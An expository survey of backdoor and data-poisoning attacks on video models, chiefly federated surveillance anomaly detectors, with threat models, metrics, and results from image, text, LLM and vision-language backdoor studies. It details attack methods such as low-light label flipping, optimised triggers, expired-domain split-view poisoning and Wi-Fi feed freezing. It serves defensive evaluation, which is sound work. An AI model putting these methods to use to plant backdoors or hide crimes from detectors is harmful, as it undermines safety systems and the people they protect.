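# Backdoor and Poisoning Attacks on Video Models

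## Backdoors, poisoned data and how a video model works

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model during training. The finished model performs normally until its input contains a feature the attacker chose in advance, and then it gives the answer the attacker wanted. Suppose four public agencies jointly train one model to flag assaults in surveillance footage. Before training starts, somebody at one agency relabels its low-light footage of assaults as normal activity. The shared model then detects assaults by day but misses many of them in the dark, at all four agencies. The other three agencies have no access to the first agency's footage or labels, and the misses may not look suspicious, since most cameras do worse at night. *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory attack of this kind, in which a participant tampered with both its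 labels and the update it sent to the server.

Researchers have studied backdoor and poisoning attacks mostly on models for images, text and graphs. Video models differ in how much of the input they discard before processing the rest, and often in how coarsely people label the training data.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means altering, adding or relabelling training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The agency in the example suffered the simplest kind, label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels but not the footage. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or with updates to them, and may also tamper with the data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places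 model poisoning mainly in joint training, where participants send updates to a server, and in supply chains, where a supplier can tamper with a model before delivering it.

Poisoning does not always leave a backdoor. Some attackers only want the model to perform badly overall, which its operators will usually notice from their ordinary accuracy figures. A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that started this field for image classifiers, Gu and colleagues stamped a small patch onto some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class.

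Nothing unusual has to happen in the training program for this to work. It searches for the weights $\theta$ that make the total error smallest, over the clean examples $D_b$ and the poisoned examples $D_p$ alike:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\left(\sum_{(x,y)\in D_b}L(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\in D_p}L(f_\theta(\tilde x),\tilde y)\right)$$

Here $L$ measures how far the model's output $f_\theta(x)$ is from the label $y$. Both sums are low if the model relies on the trigger when it is present and on ordinary content otherwise.

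A patch is an artificial trigger, while natural triggers, such as low light, motion blur and frame lag, also occur in ordinary footage. To use a patch, someone has to put it in front of the camera or edit the file, whereas low light occurs every evening without the attacker's help. Such a common trigger fits poorly with the usual account, given in the glossary by Vassilev and colleagues, that for these attacks to be effective "the trigger must be rare in the normal operating environment", because frequent failures would make users suspicious. An attacker who uses low light relies instead on operators expecting poor footage to give poor results.

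Attacks also differ in what they do to labels. A poisoned-label attack, also called a corrupted-label or dirty-label attack, changes the labels of training examples and sometimes the examples too. A reviewer who compares videos with their labels can in principle catch it. A clean-label attack alters training examples but keeps their correct labels. An attacker might add a faint pattern to footage of normal activity so that the model associates the pattern with normality and later classifies an assault containing it as normal. This is difficult because the model can already classify such footage from its ordinary content, so training does little to make it rely on the pattern. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way around this for images, in which the attacker first distorts the chosen images to make their ordinary features less useful, then adds the trigger.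 Clean-label attacks make most sense where somebody else does the labelling. In joint training, each participant labels its own data, so an attacker can simply change the labels.

Adversarial examples differ from backdoors in that the attacker leaves the model alone and alters an input at the time of use, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. Clean training data and trustworthy weights rule out a backdoor but don't protect against adversarial examples. The literature does not always separate the two. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies as backdoors some methods that perturb the input at test time and need no access to training. Under the definitions used here, those are adversarial examples. The paper also describes true hybrids, in which a poisoned model reacts only to a specially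 computed perturbation.

### Poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, define it for the whole training set ($\alpha$) and for the examples that carry one label $k$ ($\beta_k$):

$$\alpha=\frac{|D_p|}{|D_p|+|D_b|}\qquad\qquad \beta_k=\frac{|D_{p,k}|}{|D_{p,k}|+|D_{b,k}|}$$

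A poisoning rate is nearly useless for comparing attacks unless its denominator is stated. For example, a training set might contain five videos of normal activity and five of assaults, with two of the assaults filmed in low light. If an attacker relabels those two as normal, the poisoning rate is 20% of the whole set (2/10), about 29% of the videos now labeled "normal" (2/7), or 40% of the original assault videos (2/5).

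Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from outside the target class that receive the attacker's chosen output $t$:

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{\#\{x \text{ without trigger}: f(x)=y\}}{\#\{x \text{ without trigger}\}}\qquad \text{ASR}=\frac{\#\{\tilde x \text{ with trigger},\,y\neq t: f(\tilde x)=t\}}{\#\{\tilde x \text{ with trigger},\,y\neq t\}}$$

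This test uses invented figures to compare two models on ten new videos. One model was trained on the correct labels and the other on the poisoned set.

| Test videos | Number | Untampered model correct | Backdoored model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, normal and assault | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Low light, assault | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Low light, normal | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both models have a clean accuracy of 5/6, or 83%. The backdoored model labels two of the three low-light assaults as normal, an ASR of 67%. But the untampered model already misses one of the three, which gives a base miss rate (the share of trigger-condition inputs that an untampered model gets wrong) of 33%. The tampering therefore accounts for only one of the two missed assaults counted in the ASR. This correction is often small when the trigger is a patch, because a patch should rarely affect an untampered model's output, but it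 can be most of the ASR when the trigger is low light.

The results also depend on the choice of test videos. Abbasi and colleagues' formula for the ASR includes videos from the target class. Applied to the table, it would also count the low-light video that really is normal, and the ASR would rise to 3/4. Over all ten videos, accuracy is 8/10 for the untampered model and 7/10 for the backdoored one. If a test set happens to contain the natural trigger, what looks like ordinary accuracy therefore includes the effect of the attack. The abbreviation "BA" means benign accuracy (clean accuracy) in Li and colleagues, but backdoor accuracy (ASR) in Kaur and colleagues.

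### From video file to prediction

A recognition model takes a video and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "punching" or "shaking hands". A decoder first turns the compressed file back into frames, each a grid of pixels with red, green and blue values. A ten-second video at 25 frames per second has 250 frames, and models seldom process all of them at once. Frame sampling selects the few that the model processes. It may keep every fifth frame, take consecutive frames from a random starting point, or choose frames spaced evenly over the video. A trigger in a skipped frame never reaches the network.

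Cropping comes next. In *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, Carreira and Zisserman (2017) resized each video so that its shorter side was 256 pixels, then cropped a 224 by 224 pixel square, at a random position during training and from the centre at test time. For a widescreen video, the central square covers about 43% of the image and leaves out the left and right margins.

The frames then enter a network. Network designs differ mainly in how they treat time. A 2D network is an image classifier that processes each frame separately. If it only averages its results over the frames, their order has no effect, and Carreira and Zisserman point out that such a model cannot tell opening a door from closing one. Some designers add a recurrent layer, which carries information from frame to frame. A 3D network has filters that span several frames as well as height and width, so one filter can respond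 to movement. A video transformer cuts the frames into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and computes how much information from the other patches to use in updating each one. These include patches elsewhere in the same frame and usually patches in other frames.

Carreira and Zisserman initialized their video network, I3D (short for Inflated 3D ConvNet), with weights from an image classifier. They expanded each $N\times N$ filter into an $N\times N\times N$ cube by copying its weights $N$ times along the time axis and dividing them by $N$. A video that repeats a single image therefore produces the same response as that image did in the classifier. Training then continues on real video.

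Many systems also use optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moved horizontally and vertically from one frame to the next. A separate algorithm computes these two numbers per pixel beforehand. A two-stream model runs one network on the colour frames and another on the flow, and averages their predictions. On Kinetics, a large collection of action clips, the I3D network reached 71.1% accuracy from colour alone, 63.4% from flow alone and 74.2% from both.

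How much of a video the different designs take in at a time varies widely, as Carreira and Zisserman's comparison illustrates:

| Network | Input per training clip | Input at test time |
|---|---|---|
| 2D with recurrent layer | 25 frames from 5 s | 50 frames from 10 s |
| 3D (a version of C3D) | 16 frames from 0.64 s | 240 frames from 9.6 s |
| 2D, two streams | 1 frame and 10 flow fields from 0.4 s | 25 frames and 250 flow fields from 10 s |
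| I3D, two streams | 64 frames and 64 flow fields from 2.56 s | 250 frames and 250 flow fields from 10 s |

As its last step, a model that works on short clips averages its scores for several clips to get a score for the whole video. If a class scores 0.9 on one clip and 0.1 on the other nine, its score for the video is only 0.18, so averaging can hide a brief event or trigger.

Most of the experiments on video models use one of these datasets:

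- UCF-101: short web clips of 101 kinds of human action, on the order of 10,000 videos.
- HMDB-51: a similarly small set with 51 kinds of action, largely from films.
- Kinetics: 400 kinds of action with at least 400 clips each, every clip about ten seconds long and from a different YouTube video.
- UCF-Crime: 1,900 uncut surveillance videos, 128 hours in all, half of them normal and half containing one of 13 kinds of anomaly, such as assault, burglary or road accident.

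### Frozen features and video-level labels

Video anomaly detection, the flagging of unusual events in surveillance footage, adds two practices that affect poisoning. The first is the use of a frozen feature extractor. Developers take a network already trained on another task, keep its weights fixed, and use the output of a late layer as a summary of each stretch of video. They then train only a small scoring network on these summaries. I3D is a common choice of extractor, and Kaur and colleagues used it to reduce every video to 1,024 numbers. Newer designs such as *VigilFormer* (2026), which samples 200 snippets from each video in training, still use a frozen I3D. *Parser-Free VLM Verification for Federated Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a frozen CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

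In this arrangement, tampered labels can alter only the small scoring network. A trigger can work only if it changes the extractor's output, because the scoring network receives nothing else. A backdoor in the extractor would carry over to every system built on it, and inspecting the local training labels would not reveal it.

The second practice is labelling whole videos. Marking the exact seconds of an assault takes annotators a long time, so Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018), in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, the work that introduced UCF-Crime, trained on labels that state only whether a video contains an anomaly somewhere. They cut every video into the same number of segments and treated it as a "bag" of segments, a method known as multiple instance learning. A bag from an anomalous video $a$ must hold at least one anomalous segment; a bag from a normal video $n$ must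 hold none. The model gives each segment $V^i$ a score $f(V^i)$, and training reduces this loss:

$$\ell=\max\left(0,\;1-\max_{i\in a}f(V_a^i)+\max_{i\in n}f(V_n^i)\right)$$

The highest-scoring segment of the anomalous video should score at least 1 higher than the highest-scoring segment of the normal one. Two further terms keep the scores smooth over time and keep high scores few. *Weakly-Supervised Spatiotemporal Anomaly Detection* (Gianchandani, Tirupattur and Shah, 2026) extends the method to regions within the frame, still with one label per video.

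If an attacker labels an assault video as normal, training with this formula lowers the score of the video's highest-scoring segment, which is probably the assault itself. The attacker changes only one label and does not need to know when in the video the assault takes place.

Detectors of this kind return scores, and researchers usually evaluate them frame by frame using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random anomalous frame scores higher than a random normal one. Clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) are calculated from yes-or-no decisions, so an evaluator must first set an alarm threshold and state whether they are counting frames or whole videos.

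### Training one model across several sites

In federated learning, participants train a model together but keep their own data and send only model updates to a server. Each participant is called a client, here usually an agency or a site with its own cameras. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes how training proceeds in rounds. The server sets up a global model and sends its weights to the clients. Each client trains the model for a while on its own footage and returns the new weights. The server combines these into the next global model and sends it out to start the next round.

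Federated averaging (FedAvg) is the most common rule for combining them. With $K$ clients, where client $k$ holds $n_k$ training videos out of $n$ in total and returns the weights $w_k^{t}$ in round $t$, the size-weighted version is

$$w^{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k^{t}$$

The four clients in Kaur and colleagues' experiment held 582, 441, 349 and 148 videos. Weighting by size would give them 38%, 29%, 23% and 10% shares of the average. If the largest client raised one parameter by 0.10 and the others left it unchanged, that parameter would rise by 0.038 in the global model. The same change from the smallest client would raise it by about 0.010. The server has to trust the sizes that clients report, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that a dishonest client could overstate its own.

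The FedProx variant adds the term $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w-w^{t}\rVert^{2}$ to each client's training loss. This term penalises the client for moving its weights $w$ far from the current global weights $w^{t}$, and a larger $\mu$ makes the penalty stronger. It is meant to steady training on non-IID data, whose distribution differs from client to client. For example, one agency's cameras may record mostly road accidents while another's record mostly shoplifting. Servers can also replace the plain average with robust aggregation rules, which limit the influence of outlying or malicious updates, but with non-IID data an honest client with unusual footage may also send an outlying update.

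## Stating who could tamper with a video system, and where

A threat model should state who might attack a system, what they can change, what they know, what they want and what would give them away. Kaur and colleagues state nearly all of this for their attack on surveillance models. Their attacker controls one client of four and can change its labels, its training settings and the update it sends, but has no control over the server, the rule for combining updates or the other three clients. The attacker knows the network's design and the training settings but never sees the other clients' footage. They want the model to classify anomalies filmed in low light as normal and otherwise work as before. A fall in accuracy on the server's test set could reveal the attack. Kaur and colleagues count a fall of less than 5 percentage points as stealthy, because accuracy fluctuates by 2 to 3 points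 from round to round even in training without an attack.

Because this attacker tampers with both labels and updates, the experiment does not show what a dishonest annotator could achieve by changing labels alone. The 5-point threshold also makes sense only if the defender watches a single accuracy figure. A defender who counts missed low-light assaults separately could notice a much smaller attack.

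### Footage collected through lists of links

Many large training sets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and every user downloads the content afresh. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an outsider could exploit this through split-view poisoning, in which the people who compile the list see one image at an address and later users receive another. The attacker only has to buy an expired web domain that appears in the list. They can then replace every image on that domain, but they cannot change the captions or add addresses to the list. They need no inside knowledge, because the list is public.

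An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, by buying $60 worth of expired domains. Carlini and colleagues bought six such domains for each of ten datasets and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their server returned only an error message. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-text model on it. The attack made the model assign a chosen image to the wrong class 60% of the time. It needed no trigger because the attacker picks the image in advance. The team searched two datasets for signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

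The second attack, frontrunning, targets datasets built from periodic snapshots of sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's snapshots capture articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can alter an article just before it is captured. Moderators may undo the edit within minutes, but it remains in the snapshot.

Dataset maintainers can protect users from split-view poisoning by listing a cryptographic hash for each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks after the researchers warned them, but three large datasets released after the warning still came without hashes. Hashes also reject harmless changes, and websites constantly resize and re-encode images. About 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed noticeably within five months of its release. An exact check would presumably have rejected all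 of them, although the team found nothing malicious in the samples it inspected.

None of the ten datasets contains video, but video datasets are also often released as lists of links because of copyright, privacy and storage constraints. *VidChapters-7M* (2023), a large set of videos divided into titled chapters, consists of YouTube addresses and annotations. *RIVER* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about live video, supplies annotations and links for the five collections it draws on. These links can stop working. *CineMME* (2026), another video benchmark, reports that 50 of its 975 YouTube sources were unavailable when checked in July 2026.

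But the cheap version of the attack does not work on YouTube, because a deleted video, unlike an expired domain, leaves no address that a stranger can buy. YouTube also gives each upload a new address, so the original uploader cannot put a different file behind an old link. The uploader, or anyone who takes over the account, can still delete the video or edit it in limited ways. *CROWD* (2026), a dashcam dataset hosted on YouTube, warns that its footage may shrink or change after release and advises users to compare each download's duration and frame rate with the recorded values. This check would catch a trimmed video but miss an edit that preserved both values. A dataset can also reduce the number of account holders it depends on. *HAPACT* (2026), a set of film scenes showing physical impacts, draws on a single commercial channel, which lost only 0.3% of its videos over eight months in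 2020.

Uploading poisoned footage before anyone compiles the list looks easier. In *VidChapters-7M*, uploaders also wrote the chapter titles, so an attacker would control both the video and its annotation, which is more control than the image attacker had. The attacker would have to guess which videos the compilers would choose, or upload enough that some would be chosen anyway. The expired-domain weakness applies fully where links lead to smaller websites. *STRAND* (2026), a benchmark of 88 freely licensed videos, avoids the problem by distributing the files themselves. Nobody seems to have demonstrated split-view poisoning on a video dataset. Many of the datasets above are benchmarks, where tampering would distort test scores before it harmed any model.

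### Labels, pretrained models and outsourced training

An outside annotator sees the footage and decides its label but cannot alter the video or influence how training runs. That can still be a lot of access. *STRAND* recruited 50 annotators through the crowdwork platform Prolific. If 50 people split the work equally, each would control 2% of the labels, thousands of times the share of images that Carlini and colleagues replaced. Language models now do some labelling too. *MetaHarm* (2025), a dataset of harmful YouTube videos, has labels from experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo. The closest demonstration on video is the relabelling by Kaur and colleagues, though their attacker also had other powers. Giving the same videos to several annotators would expose a dishonest one, unless the footage is so dark that honest annotators also disagree.

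An attacker can also act at an earlier stage, by tampering with pretrained backbones and feature extractors. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) describes two ways to poison a public image encoder, a network that turns images into features. The attacker can interfere with the encoder's training or place poisoned images on the web for the developer to collect. Whoever downloads the encoder usually cannot check for either, because the original training data is often unavailable, as *BackdoorIDS* (2026) points out.

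Two papers demonstrate this on video. In *BadDreamer* (2026), the attacker poisoned a video world model, a network that predicts how a driving scene will continue. With the trigger in view, the model left a rider out of its predictions. A separate module, trained only on clean data with the world model frozen, then chose the unsafe driving action in 90.3% of triggered cases, compared with 17.5% with an untampered world model. In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the attacker fine-tuned a public segmentation model, which outlines objects in video, and published the altered weights. Ordinary patch poisoning worked less than 5% of the time, but a method designed for these models succeeded 95.3% of the time in one setting. Neither experiment involved an anomaly detector. The driving result is the closer parallel, since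 surveillance developers also train a small module on top of a frozen network.

Frozen extractors give attackers another place to tamper, because people often store and share the extracted features instead of the video. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026), which covers battlefield first aid, includes precomputed features for frames that its makers are not allowed to redistribute. In *Parser-Free VLM Verification for Federated Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, the clients also train on features extracted in advance. An attacker could alter a feature file without changing any video, so a reviewer watching the footage would find nothing wrong. Recomputing a sample of the features from the original videos would reveal the change, if the extractor is trustworthy and the videos are still available.

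A contractor who trains the whole model has the widest access, including the data, labels, training program and weights. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growing use of third-party data and open models to a shortage of training data and computing power, and the same shortage would lead a city to hire a contractor. The segmentation attack is good evidence of what a contractor could do, because Zhang and colleagues let their attacker rewrite the training objective. A contractor would also know what the customer wants to detect, and perhaps how the customer plans to test the model. The customer's best protection is to test the model on footage the contractor has never seen, but this only helps if the footage happens to contain the trigger.

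### Deployed cameras and federated clients

If operators retrain a model on footage from their own cameras, anyone who can walk past a camera has some access to its training data. An attacker could repeatedly do harmless things in front of a camera while wearing a distinctive coat. If the operator labels footage that raised no alarm as normal, these scenes enter the training set with correct labels, which makes this a clean-label attack. The attacker would not control how many of the clips the operator kept or when the operator retrained the model.

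Retraining can also make an existing backdoor worse without further action by an attacker. Suppose a backdoor makes a model miss assaults in low light. The missed assaults raise no alarm, so the operator files them as normal, and the next model trains on them. Kaur and colleagues used a fixed dataset, so their results do not measure this effect. Staff could interrupt the cycle by reviewing a random sample of the footage that raised no alarm.

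A federated client controls its own footage, labels, local training and updates. It also receives the current global model in every round, so it can check whether an attack is working. An attack by such a client has been demonstrated on video anomaly detection in a simplified setting. The attacker worked with extracted features and did not alter footage, and the four agencies were simulated by splitting one public dataset. The attacker changed labels and also shaped its update so that honest clients would be less likely to overwrite the backdoor.

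An honest client can still send a poisoned update, because an attacker can introduce the poison through its annotators, web footage or pretrained models. The other clients usually cannot inspect any of these.

### Poisoning without a trigger

If an attacker relabels all assaults as normal, not just those in low light, the model will tend to miss assaults in general, and ordinary accuracy tests will reveal it. Flipping labels at random is ineffective because, as Carlini and colleagues note, neural networks tolerate a great deal of random label noise. A few deliberately chosen errors can do more harm.

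Availability poisoning aims to lower accuracy overall. One form of it leaves the labels alone and adds faint noise that makes the training examples too easy. The results are known as unlearnable examples, and the basic method solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the noise added to example $x$, and $\epsilon$ limits how much any pixel may change. The attacker alternates between training a model $f_\theta$ and adjusting the noise, both to reduce the error $L$. A model later trained on the altered examples relies on the noise and learns little about the content. Unlike a backdoored model, which fails when a pattern is present, this model does badly on ordinary inputs because they lack the noise.

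The same method can protect people who do not want others to train on their videos. *Temporal Unlearnable Examples* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to object tracking. A tracker learns to find the same object in two frames of a video. A generator adds noise to the object in each frame, so the tracker learns to match the noise in one frame with the noise in the other. Protecting a video requires the video and a box around the object, which software can draw, but no access to the tracker. Training the generator took seven hours on one graphics card, using an old and simple tracker, SiamFC. The noise also worked against newer trackers. The table gives the average overlap between predicted and true boxes on clean test videos from GOT-10k, a tracking dataset.

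| Tracker | Trained on clean videos | Trained on altered videos |
|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | 35.5% | 12.1% |
| OSTrack | 71.0% | 18.0% |
| SeqTrack | 74.7% | 2.1% |
| HIPTrack | 77.4% | 43.2% |

The noise harmed HIPTrack least. Wu and colleagues attribute this to its frozen base tracker, which limits how much HIPTrack can learn from the noise. An anomaly detector with a frozen extractor might be similarly hard to harm with such noise, though the experiment did not include one. The tests applied noise to the entire training set, so a person whose clips are a tiny part of a large collection cannot count on the same protection.

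An evaluator can look for unusually low training error combined with poor test results. OSTrack's training error was lower on the altered videos than on clean ones, but its test results were far worse. Ordinary overfitting can look similar, so this pattern justifies only a closer look at the data.

The noise may not survive processing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* that image compression and purification with generative models defeat most earlier methods of protecting images. They add colour shifts to make the noise harder to remove. Video platforms compress everything they receive, which could weaken a protective signal before it reaches any tracker. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) find in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* that researchers have tested most such protections only against opponents who adapt little or not at all. This matters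 because the person who posts a video has to choose the noise once, while a developer can try new ways of removing it for years.

### Attacks on the camera feed

An attacker who wants to hide a burglary may not need to tamper with training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems*, Mumcu, Doshi and Yilmaz (2022) disrupted the Wi-Fi connection of a home security camera. The video slowed down, lost resolution, froze, and then sped up when the connection returned. The researchers then imitated these effects in two public surveillance video datasets.

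The detectors that Mumcu and colleagues examined most closely predict the next frame and flag an anomaly when the prediction is poor. Most of the disruptions make prediction harder and cause false alarms. Freezing has the opposite effect, because a still picture is easy to predict. When they froze one test video during its anomaly, the detector's signal stayed flat. A simulated disruption of about 17 seconds lowered one detector's AUC (0.5 is chance) from 0.85 to 0.684 on the first dataset and from 0.728 to 0.55 on the second.

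This attacker must be within reach of the network and time the disruption to coincide with the crime. They need no training data, weights or knowledge of the model, so a clean training process offers no protection. The researchers did not carry out a complete attack on a working surveillance system, and they showed the concealment on only one edited video. The disruption looks much like an ordinary connection fault, so an operator should respond to any frozen feed, whatever the anomaly score. Wired cameras would not be exposed to this form of attack.

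The two kinds of attack could also work together. If somebody had planted a backdoor triggered by frame lag, an attacker could activate it on demand by disrupting the Wi-Fi.

### A threat statement for four camera operators

In this example, a city's transport authority, police force, parks department and housing agency train one assault detector together. The number of videos and the training arrangement follow Kaur and colleagues; the rest is invented.

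| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | The operators use federated averaging, weighted by number of videos. All four use the same frozen I3D extractor and give each video a single label. |
| Attacker | An employee of the transport authority, which holds 582 of the operators' 1,520 videos. |
| Can change | The authority's footage, features, labels, local training and updates, and the number of videos it reports. |
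| Cannot change | The extractor, the server, the rule for combining updates, the other operators' data or the server's test set. |
| Knows | The network's design, the training settings and the global weights in every round, but not the other operators' footage or the contents of the test set. |
| Wants | Low-light assaults to score below the alarm threshold at all four operators, with daylight detection unchanged. |
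| Would give them away | Low-light assaults labelled "normal" in an outside audit of the authority's videos; a rise in the share of low-light assaults that the shared model misses; a fall in overall accuracy beyond the usual 2 to 3 points. |
| Needs a separate statement | A supplier who plants a backdoor in the extractor; an outsider who disrupts the camera network. |

The last of the three giveaways is the weakest. Suppose the server's test set has 380 videos, including 40 of assaults in low light. An untampered model misses 10 of the 40, and the backdoored model misses 20. Overall accuracy falls by 2.6 percentage points (10/380), which is within the normal variation. The miss rate for low-light assaults doubles from 25% to 50%, but the operators will see this only if they have labelled the dark test videos and count them separately.

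## Judging which results from image, text and graph models carry over

Few published attacks target a model like the four operators' detector, so anyone assessing it has to use evidence from other kinds of model. The evidence from image classifiers seems contradictory. When researchers tried image attacks on video, one well-known attack almost never worked, while five others worked almost every time. Most of the difference comes from whether the attacker could change labels and how many videos they poisoned. An evaluator therefore has to check that the attacker in an experiment had roughly the same access as the attacker in the threat statement.

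### The record on images, text and graphs

Abbasi and colleagues report that BadNets patches can reach a near-perfect attack success rate (ASR) on image classifiers with only a few poisoned images, while leaving clean accuracy almost unchanged. Real objects such as sunglasses and stickers also work as triggers in many conditions, but how well they work depends on placement, viewpoint and image quality, which all vary between surveillance cameras.

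In the clean-label attack by Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019), the attacker distorts the chosen images, either by blending them with other images inside a generative model or by adding adversarial noise, and then adds the trigger. Feature collision, another clean-label method, targets a single test image and needs no trigger. The attacker alters training images so that the network's internal features for them resemble its features for the test image. The trained model then misclassifies the test image.

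In the earliest attacks on text models, the attacker inserted an odd string such as "cf" into training sentences as a trigger and changed their labels. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes later attacks that use a property of the whole sentence, such as its syntax, and others that leave the inputs alone and change only the labels of examples that meet some condition. Relabelling low-light assaults as normal applies this label-only method to video. The method carries over well because darkness fills every frame, so frame sampling or cropping cannot remove it.

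For large language models, the number of poisoned documents appears to matter more than their share of the training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and found that a successful attack needed a nearly constant number of poisoned documents. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on video. Evaluators still have reason to record the number of poisoned videos as well as the percentage, and to doubt that a larger training set dilutes an attack.

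A graph model processes networks of nodes and links, such as bank accounts and the payments between them. To plant a trigger, an attacker usually attaches a small subgraph, a few nodes linked in a chosen pattern, to some training graphs and relabels those graphs. Little of this applies to video, because a grid of pixels has no links to add. Some action-recognition systems reduce each person to a graph of body joints, but the software that finds the joints normally returns a fixed set. An attacker could shift those joints but not easily add new ones.

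Results do not always carry over even between two models that both process images. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested attacks on two vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, with about 1% of the fine-tuning examples poisoned. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to refuse to answer whenever the trigger was present. A text trigger worked at least 99.9% of the time on both models. A BadNets patch on the picture worked 0% of the time on one model and 5.2% on the other. A second image blended over the whole picture worked 97.3% and 64.3% of the time, respectively.

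The patch seemed to have some effect in another test, where the attacker wanted the first model to comply with harmful requests. The model complied with 26.1% of them without the patch and 32.3% with it, a difference of only about six percentage points.

Image experiments usually rest on three assumptions that may not hold for video:

- **The model sees the whole input.** A video model may skip most frames and crop the others.
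- **There are relatively few possible triggers.** A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, while a clip of 32 such frames contains 4.8 million. The attacker can also choose when a trigger appears, how long it lasts and whether it changes.
- **Each class has many examples.** CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, has 5,000 training images per class. UCF-101 has about 100 training videos per class.

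A larger space of possible triggers mostly helps the attacker, since a defender trying to reconstruct an unknown trigger has more to search. But it can also make a simple trigger less effective, because a small patch on one frame is a tiny part of a 32-frame clip.

### Why a clean-label image attack failed on video

The first study of video backdoors, *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2020), found that an image attack could fail almost completely. The study applied Turner and colleagues' attack to five datasets, using a fixed patch covering about 1% of the picture to poison 30% of the training examples in one class, all correctly labelled. Zhao and colleagues argued that image attacks are likely to fail under four conditions: inputs with more dimensions (as in video), high resolution, a "sparse" dataset (many classes with few examples each),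 and poisoned examples that keep their correct labels. All five tests met the last condition. The table shows how Zhao and colleagues classified the datasets on the other three.

| Dataset | Video | High resolution | Sparse | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no | no | no | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | no | no | yes | 43.7% |
| VOC2012-10 (ten classes of photographs) | no | yes | no | 25.2% |
| UCF-10 (ten classes from UCF-101) | yes | no | no | 47.2% |
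| UCF-101 | yes | yes | yes | 1.1% |

The study's best-known result, a fall in attack success rate from 78.2% to 1.1%, is weak evidence that video itself makes backdoor attacks less effective. Moving from CIFAR-10 to ten classes of video lowered the attack success rate by 31 percentage points, less than moving to CIFAR-100 (about 35) or to larger photographs (53).

The conditions in the table also overlap more than it shows. VOC2012 has around 400 images per class, fewer than the 500 in CIFAR-100, so its low result may partly reflect a shortage of examples. UCF-10 takes its classes from UCF-101 and should have the same number of videos in each, so a shortage of examples per class cannot explain the drop in ASR from 47.2% on UCF-10 to 1.1% on UCF-101. The number of classes might explain it, because poisoning 30% of one class poisons about 3% of a ten-class dataset but only 0.3% of UCF-101.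 A model with ten classes is also more likely to pick the target class by mistake, which would raise the ASR without any backdoor.

This matters for surveillance because many anomaly detectors separate only two classes, normal and anomalous. The UCF-Crime dataset has 950 videos of each. A clean-label attack on such a detector might do much better than 1.1%, so that figure should not reassure an evaluator.

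### An optimised trigger

Zhao and colleagues raised the ASR on UCF-101 to 82.2% by replacing the fixed patch with a computed one. Their attacker first trains an untampered model $F$ on the clean training set and then searches for a pattern that makes this model mistake other videos for the target class:

$$\min_{t}\sum_{i=1}^{M}L\big(F((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot t),\,y_t\big)$$

The $x_i$ are $M$ training videos from every class except the target class $y_t$, and $L$ measures the model's error. The mask $m$ is 1 inside a small square in the bottom right corner and 0 elsewhere, so the pattern $t$ replaces only the pixels in that square. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pattern can change from frame to frame, but the same pattern has to work on every video.

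The attacker next picks some videos from the target class and adds faint noise that makes them harder for $F$ to recognise. The attacker then stamps the pattern on these videos and adds them to the training set with their labels unchanged. At test time, the attacker stamps the same pattern on any video they want the model to misclassify.

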